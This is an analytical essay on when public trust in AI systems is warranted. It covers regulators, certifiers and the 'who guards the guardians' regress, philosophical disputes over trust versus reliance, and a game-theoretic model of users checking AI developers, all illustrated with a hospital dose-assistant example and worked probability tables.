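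Schneier does not expect the market to produce trustworthy AI, because companies can profit from exploiting users. In his view, governments would have to set safety rules and require companies to disclose when they use AI and how they train it. Governments would also need ways to detect violations, and penalties large enough to change behaviour. These rules should bind the people and companies that control AI, since AI systems cannot take responsibility. Schneier would also give companies that handle personal data a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act in the client's interests, like that of a doctor or lawyer. He also proposes that universities, non-profit groups or governments build public AI models, which would be accountable to the public politically as well as through the market.

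If Schneier is right about companies, a well-known brand is a poor basis for default trust unless the law backs it. The law can also make trust reasonable when the brand does not. Duenser and Douglas call this procedural trust, and observe that people can distrust a company while trusting the regulations it complies with. Strict controls may make a company's good conduct look like mere obedience. This hardly matters to a patient who only wants the right dose, unless the rules have gaps and the patient has to depend on the company's motives.

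### What people trust when they trust AI

On the institutional view, people trust something larger than a piece of software. Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, treat AI as a complex system within an institution. They want to avoid restricting trustworthiness to full moral agents, which would make talk of trustworthy AI senseless, and reducing it to reliability, which would make a good hammer trustworthy.

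They propose three conditions: an AI system must be competent at its task, respond to the morally important facts of the situation in which people use it, and publicly provide evidence of both. Suppose a hospital uses AI to help decide which patients qualify for a transplant. A system that predicted survival accurately would meet the first condition but fail the second if it ignored a fact that ought to count, such as how long each patient had waited. If the hospital kept its methods secret, the system would fail the third even if every decision was right.

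Purves and colleagues apply their account only to decisions about whether someone qualifies for a benefit or a harm, so it does not cover the dose assistant. A hospital that offers the assistant could still reasonably adopt the same conditions.

Goldhaber's essay about AI advisers, *The Levels of Trust*, examines the outside pressures on an AI system. At the object level, people assess whether an adviser's answers are consistently true and leave out nothing important. At the process level, they assess how it reached those answers by asking whether someone can trace the sources and whether it presents competing views fairly. At the system level, they consider how it would behave under different incentives and under pressure from people who want to influence it.

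Goldhaber imagines an adviser that gives excellent help with a trip to Paris, then suddenly tells the user to go to Des Moines, where the company that runs the adviser is based, and invest in Des Moines merchandise. In another case, 99 per cent of the answers are true and the other 1 per cent are biased, at important moments. Even if the bias fell at random and the user could always recognise it, they would have more than a one-in-three chance of asking 100 questions without encountering it. Users can learn little from an adviser's good record about what it will do once someone has a reason to corrupt it.

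For this reason Goldhaber wants different guarantees at the system level. Developers would produce safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Public institutions would verify these arguments, and automated audits would make this feasible at scale. Goldhaber is optimistic that AI can help build these tools, but also expects governments to press for censorship if an AI system becomes an important source of voting advice. This complicates Schneier's proposals, because the government that enforces the rules may also want to influence the system's answers.

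### Whether default trust needs evidence

Philosophers have a related dispute about testimony, or learning by being told. In *Content Preservation* (1993), Tyler Burge argued that people are entitled to accept what they are told, provided they understand it, unless they have stronger reasons not to. He reasoned that an intelligible message normally comes from a rational source, and that a rational source is normally a guide to the truth. On his view, hearers don't need evidence about the speaker or the ability to give this argument themselves.

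Elizabeth Fricker rejected any such general right in *Against Gullibility* (1994). She held that hearers should assess whether a speaker is sincere and knows the subject. They need not investigate deliberately, but they should be alert enough to notice signs that the speaker is untrustworthy.

On Burge's principle, a patient may accept a hospital's statement that its dose assistant is safe until something counts against it, such as a news report of wrong doses. The principle is harder to extend to the assistant's own answers. Language models can produce fluent sentences whether or not they are true, so a coherent answer is weaker evidence that its source is reliable.

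Fricker's principle sets a stricter standard for the patient, but the grounds it requires can be about the hospital. The patient might know that the hospital employs pharmacists and that it could be sued over wrong doses. This fits the institutional view fairly well, because people are usually better at judging hospitals than at judging language models. Her principle also resembles the causal test, since both depend on whether trust would respond if something were wrong. Still, a patient could meet either philosopher's standard while trusting a hospital that has secretly stopped checking its software.

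### When default trust passes the causal test

Default trust can pass Jacovi and Miller's test if an institution connects that trust to the system's trustworthiness, as the hospital's pharmacists do when they check the dose assistant. If an update introduces a serious fault, somebody must detect it and then warn patients, withdraw the assistant or punish its maker.

These responses affect trust differently. A warning lowers patients' trust if it reaches them. Withdrawal stops them from acting on the faulty answers, whatever they believe. A fine they never hear about leaves their trust unchanged, though the prospect of one may persuade the company to test its next update properly. Private punishment can therefore make trust appropriate more often, but it does not make trust respond to a fault that has occurred.

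To see how much depends on each step, suppose hospitals use 1,000 different AI assistants, 100 of which would develop a serious fault within a year without regulation.

| What the regulator does | Faulty assistants still in use | Share of those in use |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| Detects 80 faults and withdraws half of those assistants | 60 of 960 | 6.3% |
| Detects 80 faults and withdraws all of those assistants | 20 of 920 | 2.2% |
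| Detects and withdraws at the same rate, and fear of withdrawal halves the number of faults | 10 of 960 | 1.0% |

If a regulator finds most faults but acts on only half of those it finds, patients face nearly three times the risk they would if it acted on all of them. Speed also matters, because a later withdrawal does not help a patient who has already taken a wrong dose.

Default trust is also warranted only for what the institution checks. If the regulator tests the assistant's dose calculations but doesn't check whether drug companies pay for its recommendations, patients have good reason to trust the doses it gives but not the brands it recommends.

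A company can supply the connection without a regulator if it tracks its own errors and would withdraw a faulty product to protect its reputation. Trust in its brand would then pass the test. But the company has much less reason to act on faults that its customers will never notice, and Schneier's case for legal penalties is strongest for those faults.

### Trust that outlasts its safeguards

A serious objection to the institutional view is that people may keep trusting out of habit when no working institution exists. Much of the support for this objection comes from the same sociology. Lewis and Weigert report Luhmann's claim that system trust depends on the appearance that "everything seems in proper order". Giddens traces system trust partly to schooling, which teaches children to respect technical knowledge long before they learn how fallible it is. He also describes this trust as tacit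 acceptance of circumstances that leave people few alternatives.

Morgner argues that system trust is easier to establish than trust in a person but harder to turn into distrust. It survives individual disappointments, and people may not know what would show that a whole system had stopped working. The historian Geoffrey Hosking, in *Why We Need a History of Trust*, observes that people often keep trusting well after the evidence begins to suggest they should not. They trust banks that do not hold enough gold to back their paper money, and obey governments that could never enforce all their orders. Hosking thinks civilised life needs this "acquiescence by inertia".

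Patients might therefore trust the dose assistant equally in every row of the table above. Such systemic trust is unwarranted, because the white coats and the hospital's name would look the same even if its pharmacists stopped checking the assistant. Other patients may have unwarranted systemic trust because they wrongly assume that a regulator tests such assistants as it tests medicines.

Defenders can reply that they never endorsed this kind of trust. Knowles and Richards say that the public has good reason not to trust AI without regulation that holds its makers to account, so they too would call these patients mistaken. This reply answers the charge that defenders approve of blind trust, but it does not help the patients, because trusting a safeguard that has lapsed feels the same to them as trusting one that works.

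Another reply is that people are less gullible than the objection implies. Knowles and Richards attribute public distrust of AI to an awareness that safeguards are missing. Luhmann thought that a symbolic event, such as the discovery that scientists had falsified data, could suddenly destroy confidence. Giddens describes people as mixing deference with scepticism, with some drinking bottled water because they distrust the tap but few giving up piped water altogether. But Knowles and Richards also blame science fiction and overexcited marketing for people's fears, so some of the distrust has little to do with safeguards. A collapse of confidence after a scandal also comes too late for those already harmed, and may put people off sound systems.

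A better reply is that only some people have to be alert. Journalists, patients' groups and lawyers can watch the institution on everyone's behalf. Knowles and Richards welcome lawsuits against AI systems, partly because these help establish norms. If a patients' group discovered that the hospital had stopped its checks and told the press, thousands of people who had never thought about the checks might stop using the assistant. Their earlier trust would have been habitual, but it would still have depended on the checks. This works only if outsiders can find out what the hospital does, which is another reason to keep the records that Knowles and Richards want.

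Patients can also ask who checks the assistant and whether the checkers have ever withdrawn one. Public withdrawals are useful evidence, but their absence is ambiguous, because it could mean that every assistant was sound or that nobody looked. And if a regulator made a show of withdrawing small companies' assistants while leaving a powerful company alone, patients who saw only the announcements would think the institution was working.

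## The view that trust mediators cannot themselves be shown to be trustworthy

The institutional view depends on somebody competent checking AI systems and acting on the results. Sceptics ask how the public could know that the checkers do this. Patients who cannot judge a dose assistant probably cannot judge the body that certifies it either. Appointing a second body to supervise the first raises the same question about the second. The worry is much older than AI. Brennan (2000), in *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem*, treats "who shall guard the guardians?" as the central question in designing institutions, and quotes David Hume's advice that anyone who draws up a constitution should suppose every man to be "a knave".

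Bodó makes the most detailed sceptical argument about digital technology, focusing on systems that help strangers trust one another. The sociologist Susan Shapiro's older argument about auditors, inspectors and insurers applies more directly to the people who certify AI.

### Bodó's argument

Bodó starts from the claim that modern societies produce trust between strangers by organising distrust. Auditors examine companies' accounts, courts enforce contracts, insurers cover losses, and the branches of government limit one another's power. Nobody has to be certain that any one of these bodies is honest, because others are watching it. But most of these arrangements work within a single country, while digital networks cross borders. Some developers also design their technology to resist outside control. As a result, much of people's trust in strangers now depends on technologies that largely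 escape the checks on older institutions.

Rating platforms produce trust through reputation, blockchains through control, and machine-learning systems through insight. The American credit-scoring industry was the first to detach a person's reputation from any particular place or community. Today's platforms do not necessarily verify what they collect about people, and a black market has developed for profiles with good reputations. A blockchain reduces a seller's need to know whether an anonymous buyer is honest. Google's PageRank provides insight by using the links between web pages to estimate how relevant each page is.

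In a shorter essay, *The commodification of trust*, Bodó argues that reputation systems control people's relationship to the past, blockchains control what people can do in the present, and predictions make the future seem manageable. Companies sell all three as products.

A traveller who trusts a host because of a five-star rating relies on the rating system, yet the platform expects travellers to make their own checks and offers them little help if the rating misleads them. Bodó therefore asks whether anyone outside the company could show that such a system deserves trust. He considers its ability, benevolence and integrity, the three grounds for trust that Mayer and colleagues proposed.

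Outsiders cannot easily assess a trust mediator's ability because developers change the technology often, its outputs may be probabilistic, and it may personalise them for each user. One person's good experience today is therefore poor evidence of what another person will get tomorrow. Only the companies have the data to pool many people's experiences, so users have to guess at the mediator's ability from what other users seem to believe. Bodó compares this to Keynes's beauty contest, in which each judge tries to pick the face that the other judges will pick.

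The organisation behind the technology is hard to assess too. Human staff, unlike software, cannot serve millions of extra users cheaply, so companies have a financial reason to standardise complaint handling or send it to subcontractors in low-income countries. People whose posts a platform has removed often struggle to find out why.

Bodó doubts the company's benevolence because of differences in knowledge and power. The company knows intimate details about its users, who know almost nothing about its internal rules or its deals with other businesses. Shareholders can influence the company through its board and share price, advertisers through their fees, and governments through regulation. Users have no comparable influence, and they may lose too much by leaving if everyone else is on the platform. Bodó says their trust then resembles religious faith more than calculation.

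On integrity, Bodó argues that companies that set out to disrupt existing practices cannot be expected to share the values those practices embodied. A company that applies one set of rules worldwide will also meet communities whose values conflict. Automation may make such conflicts more visible, as when a Twitter system intended to remove Nazi hate speech reportedly began filtering Republican politicians.

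Bodó concludes that at best nobody can establish whether these mediators are trustworthy. At worst, the mediators cannot produce trust reliably, do not serve their users' interests or lack integrity, so people have no reason to trust them.

These reasons support different conclusions. The argument about ability shows that evidence is missing, and someone with access to the company's data could supply it. The argument about benevolence offers some evidence, since a user who knows that advertisers pay for a service has a reason to be wary of it. The argument about integrity is partly about what should count as trustworthy, which data cannot settle.

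"Impossible" also seems too strong for obstacles that Bodó hopes to reduce. The shorter essay says that societies should make these systems more trustworthy and stop using them if they can't. Societies can follow that advice only if someone can tell whether a system has become more trustworthy. The argument is more plausible as a claim about present arrangements than about what anyone could ever know.

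### Bodó's remedy and who bears the risk

Bodó accepts that technical safeguards such as open code and decentralised control are necessary, but doubts they are enough. The company also needs internal governance, with clear rules, fair procedures for settling disputes and ways to correct mistakes. Outside the company, it must be legally clear who has jurisdiction over it and how they can enforce their decisions. Bodó also wants these technologies to have local ties in each place where people use them. Where a company stores its data, where it develops its technology and how it deals with local professional associations all affect how much local people can see and control.

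For the dose assistant, this might mean that patients could contest an answer, a national regulator had power over the developer, and pharmacists' associations could inspect error reports. The aim is to bring the technology within the network of organised distrust, so that several bodies would notice if the assistant got worse.

Some blockchain enthusiasts hope to do without such institutions. Bodó and Weigl (2025) reply in *The Frameworks of Trust and Trustlessness Around Algorithmic Control Technologies* that blockchains still depend on people, including the developers who write the code and the "miners" whose computers maintain the ledger. Whether these people deserve trust is much the same question as whether a bank does.

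A mediator can also protect one party at another's expense. Bodó, Weigl and Araujo (2026), in *Governance by trust mediators in the digital society*, use six domains to illustrate how digital technologies transform people's trust in one another and in institutions. They argue that these technologies create new risks and vulnerabilities and redistribute old ones, and that mediators do not always absorb risks. For example, a ride-hailing platform's ratings may protect passengers from bad drivers, but they leave drivers dependent on the platform. Bodó's shorter essay mentions the devastating consequences for platform workers who lost their accounts and scores.

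Certification could shift risk in a similar way. Suppose a hospital buys a certified dose assistant and stops making its own checks. The hospital saves money and may have a better defence if a patient sues. The patient now depends on a certifier they have probably never heard of. To judge whether certification has made anyone safer, one has to assess the patient's risk separately from the hospital's.

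### Auditors and certifiers need trust too

Fettweis and colleagues are more hopeful about mediators. In their model, a technical system has characteristics that experts can in principle measure, such as accuracy, reliability and privacy. A person selects and weighs these according to past experience and current state of mind, decides whether to trust the system, and learns from what happens. Many people cannot or do not want to interpret the measurements, so reviewers, certifiers and auditors interpret them on their behalf.

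Such mediators can change people's trust in a product even when the product stays the same. Fettweis and colleagues cite the Samsung Galaxy Note 7, a phone whose sales fell in 2016 after the media reported battery and overheating problems, although the phones had been just as dangerous before the reports. But publicity does not always have this effect. Apple's iPhone 6 achieved record sales despite reports that its case bent.

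Fettweis and colleagues admit that their model creates a "recursive challenge", because the trustworthiness of a certificate depends on the trustworthiness of the certifier. They suggest regulating mediators and designing systems that users can assess as easily as possible. Most users will not be able to assess a system, but those who can may catch a certifier that misbehaves. They therefore want engineers to build systems that auditors can examine and that support reputation systems, through which past users report their experiences.

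Regulating certifiers adds another mediator, and *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (Shapiro, 1987) explains why this may reproduce the problem. People entrust their money, health and access to information to agents they cannot supervise, often because the agents are far away or know much more than they do. Societies respond by appointing guardians, such as licensing boards, auditors and insurers. But the guardians are also agents, with expert knowledge and discretion, who work largely out of sight. Shapiro asks who guards them and answers, "Trust does." When they fail, societies tend to appoint further guardians, who must also be trusted.

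Shapiro describes several reasons a seal of approval may be unreliable. An accounting firm may get half or more of its revenue from one client, so an honest negative report could ruin the firm. Firms that compete for clients may relax their standards. Some swindlers seek inspection because a pass attracts customers, and hope for an incompetent or corrupt inspector. Even an honest auditor may fail to detect a fraud that managers are determined to hide.

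Insurance does not solve the problem, because customers must trust the insurer to have the money when they claim. Shapiro reports that some swindlers reassured investors by inventing an insurance company with a logo like that of the American agency that insures bank deposits.

Shapiro also noted critics' doubts about credit-rating agencies, most of which took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated. Two decades later, these agencies helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Bodó and Weigl say this happened because the agencies put short-term profits first, despite heavy regulation.

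Still, Shapiro ends by asking why agents so rarely abuse trust when they have so many chances to. Her argument gives people a reason to examine how a certifier earns its money, but it does not justify assuming that every certifier with an opportunity to cheat does so.

Bodó's argument about ability applies less to certifiers than to platforms, because a certifier gives everyone the same verdict on a product and outsiders can compare it with what happens later. But the product may change after the verdict. Fettweis and colleagues make a related point about DES, an encryption method that is unchanged but took years to break in the 1970s and now takes minutes. A security rating therefore needs a period of validity. A dose assistant's seal could expire much sooner, because a certifier might test one model in January and the developer replace it in March.

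### How much a seal is worth

A seal is better evidence that a system is sound if unsound systems rarely get one. Suppose developers submit 200 dose assistants for certification and half are sound.

| Certifier | Sound assistants passed | Unsound assistants passed | Chance that a passed assistant is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Lenient | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 61% |
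| Strict | 95 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 90% |

A pass from the lenient certifier raises a patient's confidence only from 50 to 61 per cent, since 95 of the 155 assistants it passes are sound. A pass from the strict certifier raises it to about 90 per cent, since 95 of the 105 assistants it passes are sound. Both certifiers pass the same number of sound assistants, so a developer with a good product would see no difference between them, and both could truthfully advertise that they approve 95 per cent of sound assistants.

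The value of the seal also depends on who applies. If Shapiro's swindlers enter the market and only 20 per cent of applicants are sound, an assistant that passes the strict certifier has a 70 per cent chance of being sound, while one that passes the lenient certifier has only a 28 per cent chance.

Patients usually do not know how strict a certifier is. If half the assistants are sound, as in the earlier case, and a patient thinks the certifier is equally likely to be strict or lenient, a pass should raise the patient's confidence that the assistant is sound to 73 per cent. Suppose a second body accredits certifiers, approving 90 per cent of strict ones and 10 per cent of lenient ones. If it has approved this certifier, the patient's confidence after a pass should rise to 86 per cent. Even a perfect accreditor could raise it only to 90 per cent, because that is how confident the patient should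 be after a pass from a certifier known to be strict.

A third body that checked the accreditor could therefore add at most four percentage points. The regress is less alarming because each further layer of supervision has less uncertainty left to remove, so supervision can be useful without continuing forever. But adding supervisors cannot make a seal more informative than the examination it is based on.

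The calculation depends on knowing the pass rates, which may be unknown in practice. If a strict certifier became lenient, patients' confidence in its seal ought to fall from 90 to 61 per cent, but it would stay at 90 if they did not hear about the change. Twitter's blue check lost its meaning in this way. It originally showed that an account holder was authentic. Bodó and Weigl describe how, after Elon Musk took over the company in 2022, Twitter began selling the check by subscription and fake accounts acquired it.

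### What could stop the regress

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), the philosopher Onora O'Neill says that the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer. People need trust because every guarantee is incomplete, and someone with proof would not need to trust. If she is right, sceptics set too high a standard when they ask for a mediator beyond doubt. A more reasonable standard is that there is good evidence that the mediator is trustworthy, and that somebody would notice if it became less so.

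Several certifiers might help to meet this standard. Suppose three lenient certifiers examine the same assistant and make their mistakes independently. The chance that the assistant is sound is 61 per cent if one passes it and 80 per cent if all three do. If the second and third merely copy the first, the chance stays at 61 per cent. O'Neill similarly observes that reading extra copies of a newspaper adds no credibility to its news. In Shapiro's financial example, overworked credit analysts approved new securities without analysing them thoroughly because a respectable insurer had guaranteed them.

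Competition can even make a seal less informative. If the developer can apply to all three certifiers and advertise any pass it gets, about 94 per cent of unsound assistants will obtain at least one. A seal then raises a patient's confidence only from 50 to 52 per cent. O'Neill describes a similar incentive for British schools to choose whichever examination board sets easier papers. Rival certifiers help patients most if the developer cannot choose among them or hide a failure. It would also help if someone other than the developer paid them. Shapiro mentions a bond-rating firm that charged investors instead of the companies it rated.

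Competition between certifiers reduces the power that Bodó attributes to monopolies, and comparing certifiers' verdicts gives some evidence of their ability. But competition does little about secrecy if every certifier has to rely on data that the developer selected.

Legal liability better answers Bodó's doubts about benevolence. The Cato Institute's *How Markets Produce Trust* argues that warranties, lawsuits and customers' ability to go elsewhere hold companies to their promises. If injured patients could sue a certifier, it would have a reason to protect them even though the developer paid its fee. But patients would have to discover the harm and trace it to a fault the certifier should have found, and the certifier or its insurer would need enough money to compensate them.

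Fear of lawsuits can also make a certifier too cautious. Shapiro observes that liability leads agents to protect themselves, for instance when doctors order unnecessary tests. Suppose a frightened certifier passes only 40 per cent of sound assistants and 2 per cent of unsound ones. An assistant with its seal has a 95 per cent chance of being sound, which is higher than for the strict certifier, but it has refused 60 of the 100 sound assistants. Patients who have no pharmacist to ask might be worse off. Liability also leaves part of the ability problem unsolved, since fear of a lawsuit does not give a certifier a method of finding faults.

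Bodó's argument about ability is much weaker if certifiers publish findings that others can check. O'Neill says that people can place trust well when they can trace a claim to its source and run some checks on it. A certifier could publish the questions it asked the dose assistant, the answers it received and the version it tested. A university pharmacist could then repeat the test. Most patients would never read the results, but they would benefit if a few experts did and made any errors public. Fettweis and colleagues have this safeguard in mind when they ask engineers to make systems easier to assess.

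Companies will resist publishing some of this. Shapiro points out that investors rely on auditors partly because opening a company's books to everyone would reveal trade secrets to competitors. Developers could also tune an assistant to perform well on published questions, so a certifier would have to keep writing new ones. O'Neill warns that publishing more information can confuse people unless someone they already trust sorts and assesses it. For accountability, she prefers that independent people with enough time and experience judge an institution's work and report on it. These people would also be mediators, but others could examine their reasoning.

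A public record of a certifier's past verdicts would let people judge it by its results. Lie-Panis (2026), in *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians*, argues that reputation keeps institutions honest, so that "the guarded guard the guardians". In the example with equal numbers of sound and unsound applicants, about two of every 20 assistants the strict certifier passed would turn out to be unsound, compared with about eight of every 20 for the lenient one. Anyone who followed 20 such cases would have a good chance of telling the two certifiers apart.

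This works only if people discover the faults. If they discovered just a quarter of them, the strict certifier's record would show about one fault in every 40 passes, and the lenient certifier's about four. Over 20 passes, chance could easily hide the difference. A record is most useful for errors that pharmacists can catch, such as wrong doses. It would reveal much less about secret payments from drug companies, which are closer to Bodó's concern about benevolence. A certifier might also protect its record by refusing to examine difficult products. O'Neill describes hospitals responding to a similar incentive by concentrating on the procedures that shorten waiting lists fastest, even if other patients have greater medical need.

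None of these measures settles disagreements about values, which Bodó discusses under integrity. Two hospitals might agree on every fact about a dose assistant but disagree about whether it should recommend a cheaper medicine that works slightly less well. A certifier can state which standard it applied, so a hospital with different priorities knows to ignore the seal. Local bodies could set their own standards, as Bodó's remedy would allow, but patients and hospitals would then have to learn what each seal meant, which is part of the work certifiers were supposed to save them.

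## The view that people should check AI systems and not trust them

Some philosophers think "trust" is the wrong word for anyone's attitude to an AI system, however good the system is. Other writers accept the word but think people are safer if they keep checking. These arguments are separate, because someone could believe that trusting a machine makes no sense and still act on its answers without checking them.

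### Whether trust in AI makes sense

The conceptual argument starts from a distinction between trust and reliance, which the philosopher Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). People rely on seat belts, tides and one another's habits. To trust someone, on Baier's account, is to rely on their goodwill, which means accepting "vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". A patient would feel betrayed by a doctor who prescribed a harmful drug in return for a bribe, and could demand an explanation, but might only be annoyed by bathroom scales that gave the wrong weight.

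Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applied this distinction to AI. Affective accounts of trust, such as Baier's, require the trusted party to be motivated by goodwill. Normative accounts require it to have obligations and deserve blame for breaking them. AI systems meet neither condition because they have no feelings and cannot bear responsibility. On rational accounts, trusting only means judging that the other party will probably do what one expects. AI systems can be trusted in this sense, but Ryan thinks it describes reliance rather than trust.

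Ryan's *In AI We Trust* also concludes that calling machines trustworthy devalues trust between people, makes machines seem human and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use them. The last of these harms seems the most serious. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi's (2025) survey of the dispute, cites the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's warning that companies will try to escape liability by blaming a system's autonomy. Schneier similarly complains that people mistake services for friends.

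If the argument is right, calling an AI system untrustworthy makes as little sense as calling it trustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* and compare using either label to giving a number a colour. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group behind the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the guidelines' central idea "conceptual nonsense".

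Zanotti and colleagues accept that today's systems lack motives and obligations, but they want to keep the idea of trustworthy AI, and they ask what people need it for. The European guidelines list seven requirements, and only one, technical robustness and safety, covers how well a system performs. The others include privacy, fairness and accountability. A program that detects skin cancer may match doctors in tests yet do worse on dark skin because its training data contained too few examples of it. It may also be too opaque for anyone to reconstruct how it reached a diagnosis. Zanotti and colleagues want a word for systems that are reliable and also meet ethical requirements like these, and they think "trustworthy" is the right one.

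They treat trust in AI and trust between people as two notions with a common core. In their example, someone climbs a rickety ladder while a colleague, Jessie, holds it. The climber needs Jessie to be able to hold it, and is also reassured by Jessie's moral obligation not to let go on purpose. People who depend on an AI system are also vulnerable and want more than reliability, but their reassurance comes from fairness, transparency and human oversight instead of goodwill.

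This reply gives the word a clear use but concedes much to Ryan, who could support every requirement on the European list and call the result a reliable and fair system. The obligation to make an AI system fair also belongs to its developer rather than to the system, whereas the climber is reassured by an obligation that Jessie has.

Durán and Pozzi describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". They identify four main ways of defending trust in AI, each of which has problems.

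| Defence of trust in AI | Objection |
|---|---|
| AI systems have a minimal kind of agency, because they play a designed part in human activities | Minimal agency may not be enough to make a system responsible for anything |
| Trust is reliance without monitoring, and requires no motives or obligations | It is unclear why giving up monitoring should turn reliance into something else |
| Doctors who let a system answer some questions give it discretion, and its makers then have a duty to ensure that it works | This may only be trust in the makers |
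| Trust in AI is really trust in the people behind it | The makers of a system that learns cannot always foresee what it will do |

Durán and Pozzi do not take sides, but they note that every defence requires the system to be reliable first, and that reliability is already difficult to establish. In *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?*, Alvarado (2023) argues more narrowly that if AI deserves any trust, it is only the kind people place in a source because it can provide information.

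In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2026) develops the idea that trust is reliance with little monitoring. Ferrario treats trust as a property that reliance has to a greater or lesser degree. Someone who acts on a system's answers and rarely checks them trusts it a lot. Confidence in the system also raises trust, so a doctor whose hospital requires certain checks can still trust it highly. In support, Ferrario cites a later essay, from 2013, in which Baier writes that trust involves "economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits". But Ferrario expects some philosophers will always want trust in AI to resemble trust between people.

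The dispute makes little difference to a patient who has just received an answer from the dose assistant, because even a patient who agrees with Ryan has to decide whether to take the dose without looking it up. The argument matters more after a mistake, because a patient who accepts it will complain to the developer or the hospital rather than blame the software.

### Healthy distrust

Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, make a practical case for wariness. They use "healthy distrust" to mean a justified careful or negative stance, partly reasoned and partly felt, towards a particular use of AI in a particular setting. For example, if a health insurer uses a certified system to predict customers' illnesses and set their premiums, customers have a reason to distrust it because the insurer earns more when their risk scores are too high. Paaßen and colleagues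 think this distrust may be justified even if the insurer never inflates a score.

Under Mehrotra and colleagues' equation, a customer who doubts an accurate score undertrusts the system. But the customer may be objecting to how the insurer uses the score, and the score's accuracy does not make that use fair. Healthy distrust is therefore partly a judgement about institutions, and testing the software cannot show whether that judgement is right.

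Paaßen and colleagues also argue that trust and distrust in the same system can coexist. Someone who understands a system's limits will trust it on the tasks it was trained for and distrust it on others, which is much the same as Lee and See's functional specificity. The insurer's customer, however, could trust the system's predictions while distrusting its purpose. This case fits well with Scharowski and colleagues' finding that trust and distrust behave like two separate qualities.

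The psychological evidence for distrust is mixed. In experiments that Paaßen and colleagues cite, people in a distrustful frame of mind outperformed trusting people in unusual situations, where routine strategies work badly. But distrust also makes people reject correct information. Mayo, a psychologist they cite, recommends pausing to consider whether a claim is accurate before accepting or rejecting it. This mainly helps people who already know something about the subject, and people often consult an AI because they lack that knowledge.

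Distrust also has to rest on something the person does trust. A doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis usually does so because it conflicts with their own experience. A computer scientist with no medical training might doubt the same diagnosis after noticing a flaw in the image. Most patients have neither the medical experience nor the technical knowledge to notice such problems.

Even well-founded distrust may be useless to someone who cannot act on it. Welfare applicants may have to accept an automated decision they distrust, and workplace rules may require employees to follow a system. Paaßen and colleagues borrow Luhmann's distinction between risks, which people take by their own decisions, and dangers, which others impose on them. A hospital that adopts an AI system takes a risk, while its patients may only face a danger. Telling those patients to be vigilant gives them a task they lack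 the power to carry out.

Paaßen and colleagues admit that distrust can delay useful systems, but they think the delay is worthwhile for many current uses of AI, given past cases of discrimination and surveillance. This argument is persuasive for the insurer's scores, but less so for a reliable dose assistant whose users have no pharmacist to ask.

### Vigilance without constant checking

*Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware"), a philosophical paper, tries to combine trust with caution. On its account, people trust a system when they stop questioning whether it is doing its job. They should also have epistemic vigilance, a disposition to suspend this trust when signs of malfunction appear. Vigilance in this sense does not include looking for such signs, because that would be incompatible with trust. A trusting but vigilant driver does not test the brakes before every corner, but pulls over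 if they start to grind.

Checking an AI's answers is difficult because a wrong answer may give no sign that it is wrong. A vigilant patient would notice if an AI assistant recommended a hundred tablets, but probably not if it recommended a dose 30 per cent too high. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

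Errors that give no warning go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. United Nations University's *The “Doubt and Cross-Validate” Protocol* therefore recommends habitual verification. It tells users to ask how quickly they could detect an error and how much damage it could do before they intervened. These are good questions, but regular checking takes time and effort.

### A model of trusting and checking

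In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) used game theory to study what happens when checking is costly. Like Ferrario, they treat trust as reduced monitoring. Their model has two groups, users and developers, who interact repeatedly. In the main numerical example, each user deals with a developer for ten rounds.

A developer makes either only safe AI or only unsafe AI. It earns 4 units each time someone uses its system. A safe developer loses 0.5 a round, while an unsafe one incurs a penalty each time someone uses its system. The user gains 4 from using a safe system and loses 0.8 from using an unsafe one. Each check reduces the user's payoff.

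The table shows the average payoffs per round from their formulas if a check costs 0.5 and the penalty is only 0.1. A safe developer earns 3.50 a round from anyone who uses its system.

| What the user does | User's payoff if the AI is safe | User's payoff if the AI is unsafe | Unsafe developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses it, never checks | 4.00 | −0.80 | 3.90 |
| Never uses it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
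| Checks every round, and stops using it if it was unsafe | 3.50 | −0.58 | 0.39 |
| Does the same, but after three safe rounds checks only a quarter of the time | 3.76 | −0.58 | 0.39 |
| Does the same, but after three unsafe rounds checks only a quarter of the time | 3.50 | −0.32 | 0.39 |

If nobody checks, an unsafe developer earns 3.90 and a safe one 3.50. Users who check abandon an unsafe developer after one round. With these payoffs, and if everyone else uses the system, safety becomes more profitable once about 12 per cent of users check.

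But once developers build safe systems, users who never check get 4.00 and everyone else gets less. Users therefore have a reason to leave checking to others, and when too many do, developers again gain more from building unsafe AI. Bashir and colleagues found these cycles when they simulated very large populations with a checking cost of 0.5. When the cost was low, developers quickly became safe. When it was 1, a quarter of the benefit of a safe system, most users first adopted AI without checking. Developers exploited this by making unsafe systems, and users then stopped using AI.

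The payoffs help to explain the collapse. At a checking cost of 1, a user who checks an unsafe developer every round loses 1.08 a round on average, while one who never checks loses 0.80, because the cost of constant checking exceeds the harm it prevents.

Bashir and colleagues' mathematical analysis found three main outcomes that can last:

- Nobody uses AI and developers make unsafe systems. This is stable if unsafe AI leaves users worse off than no AI.
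- Everyone uses unsafe AI. This is stable if it still leaves users better off than no AI and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Everyone uses safe AI. This is stable if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

When unsafe AI is harmful and the penalty is large, the first and last outcomes are both stable. Which one a society reaches depends on where it starts, and users who check AI systems can help steer it towards safe AI.

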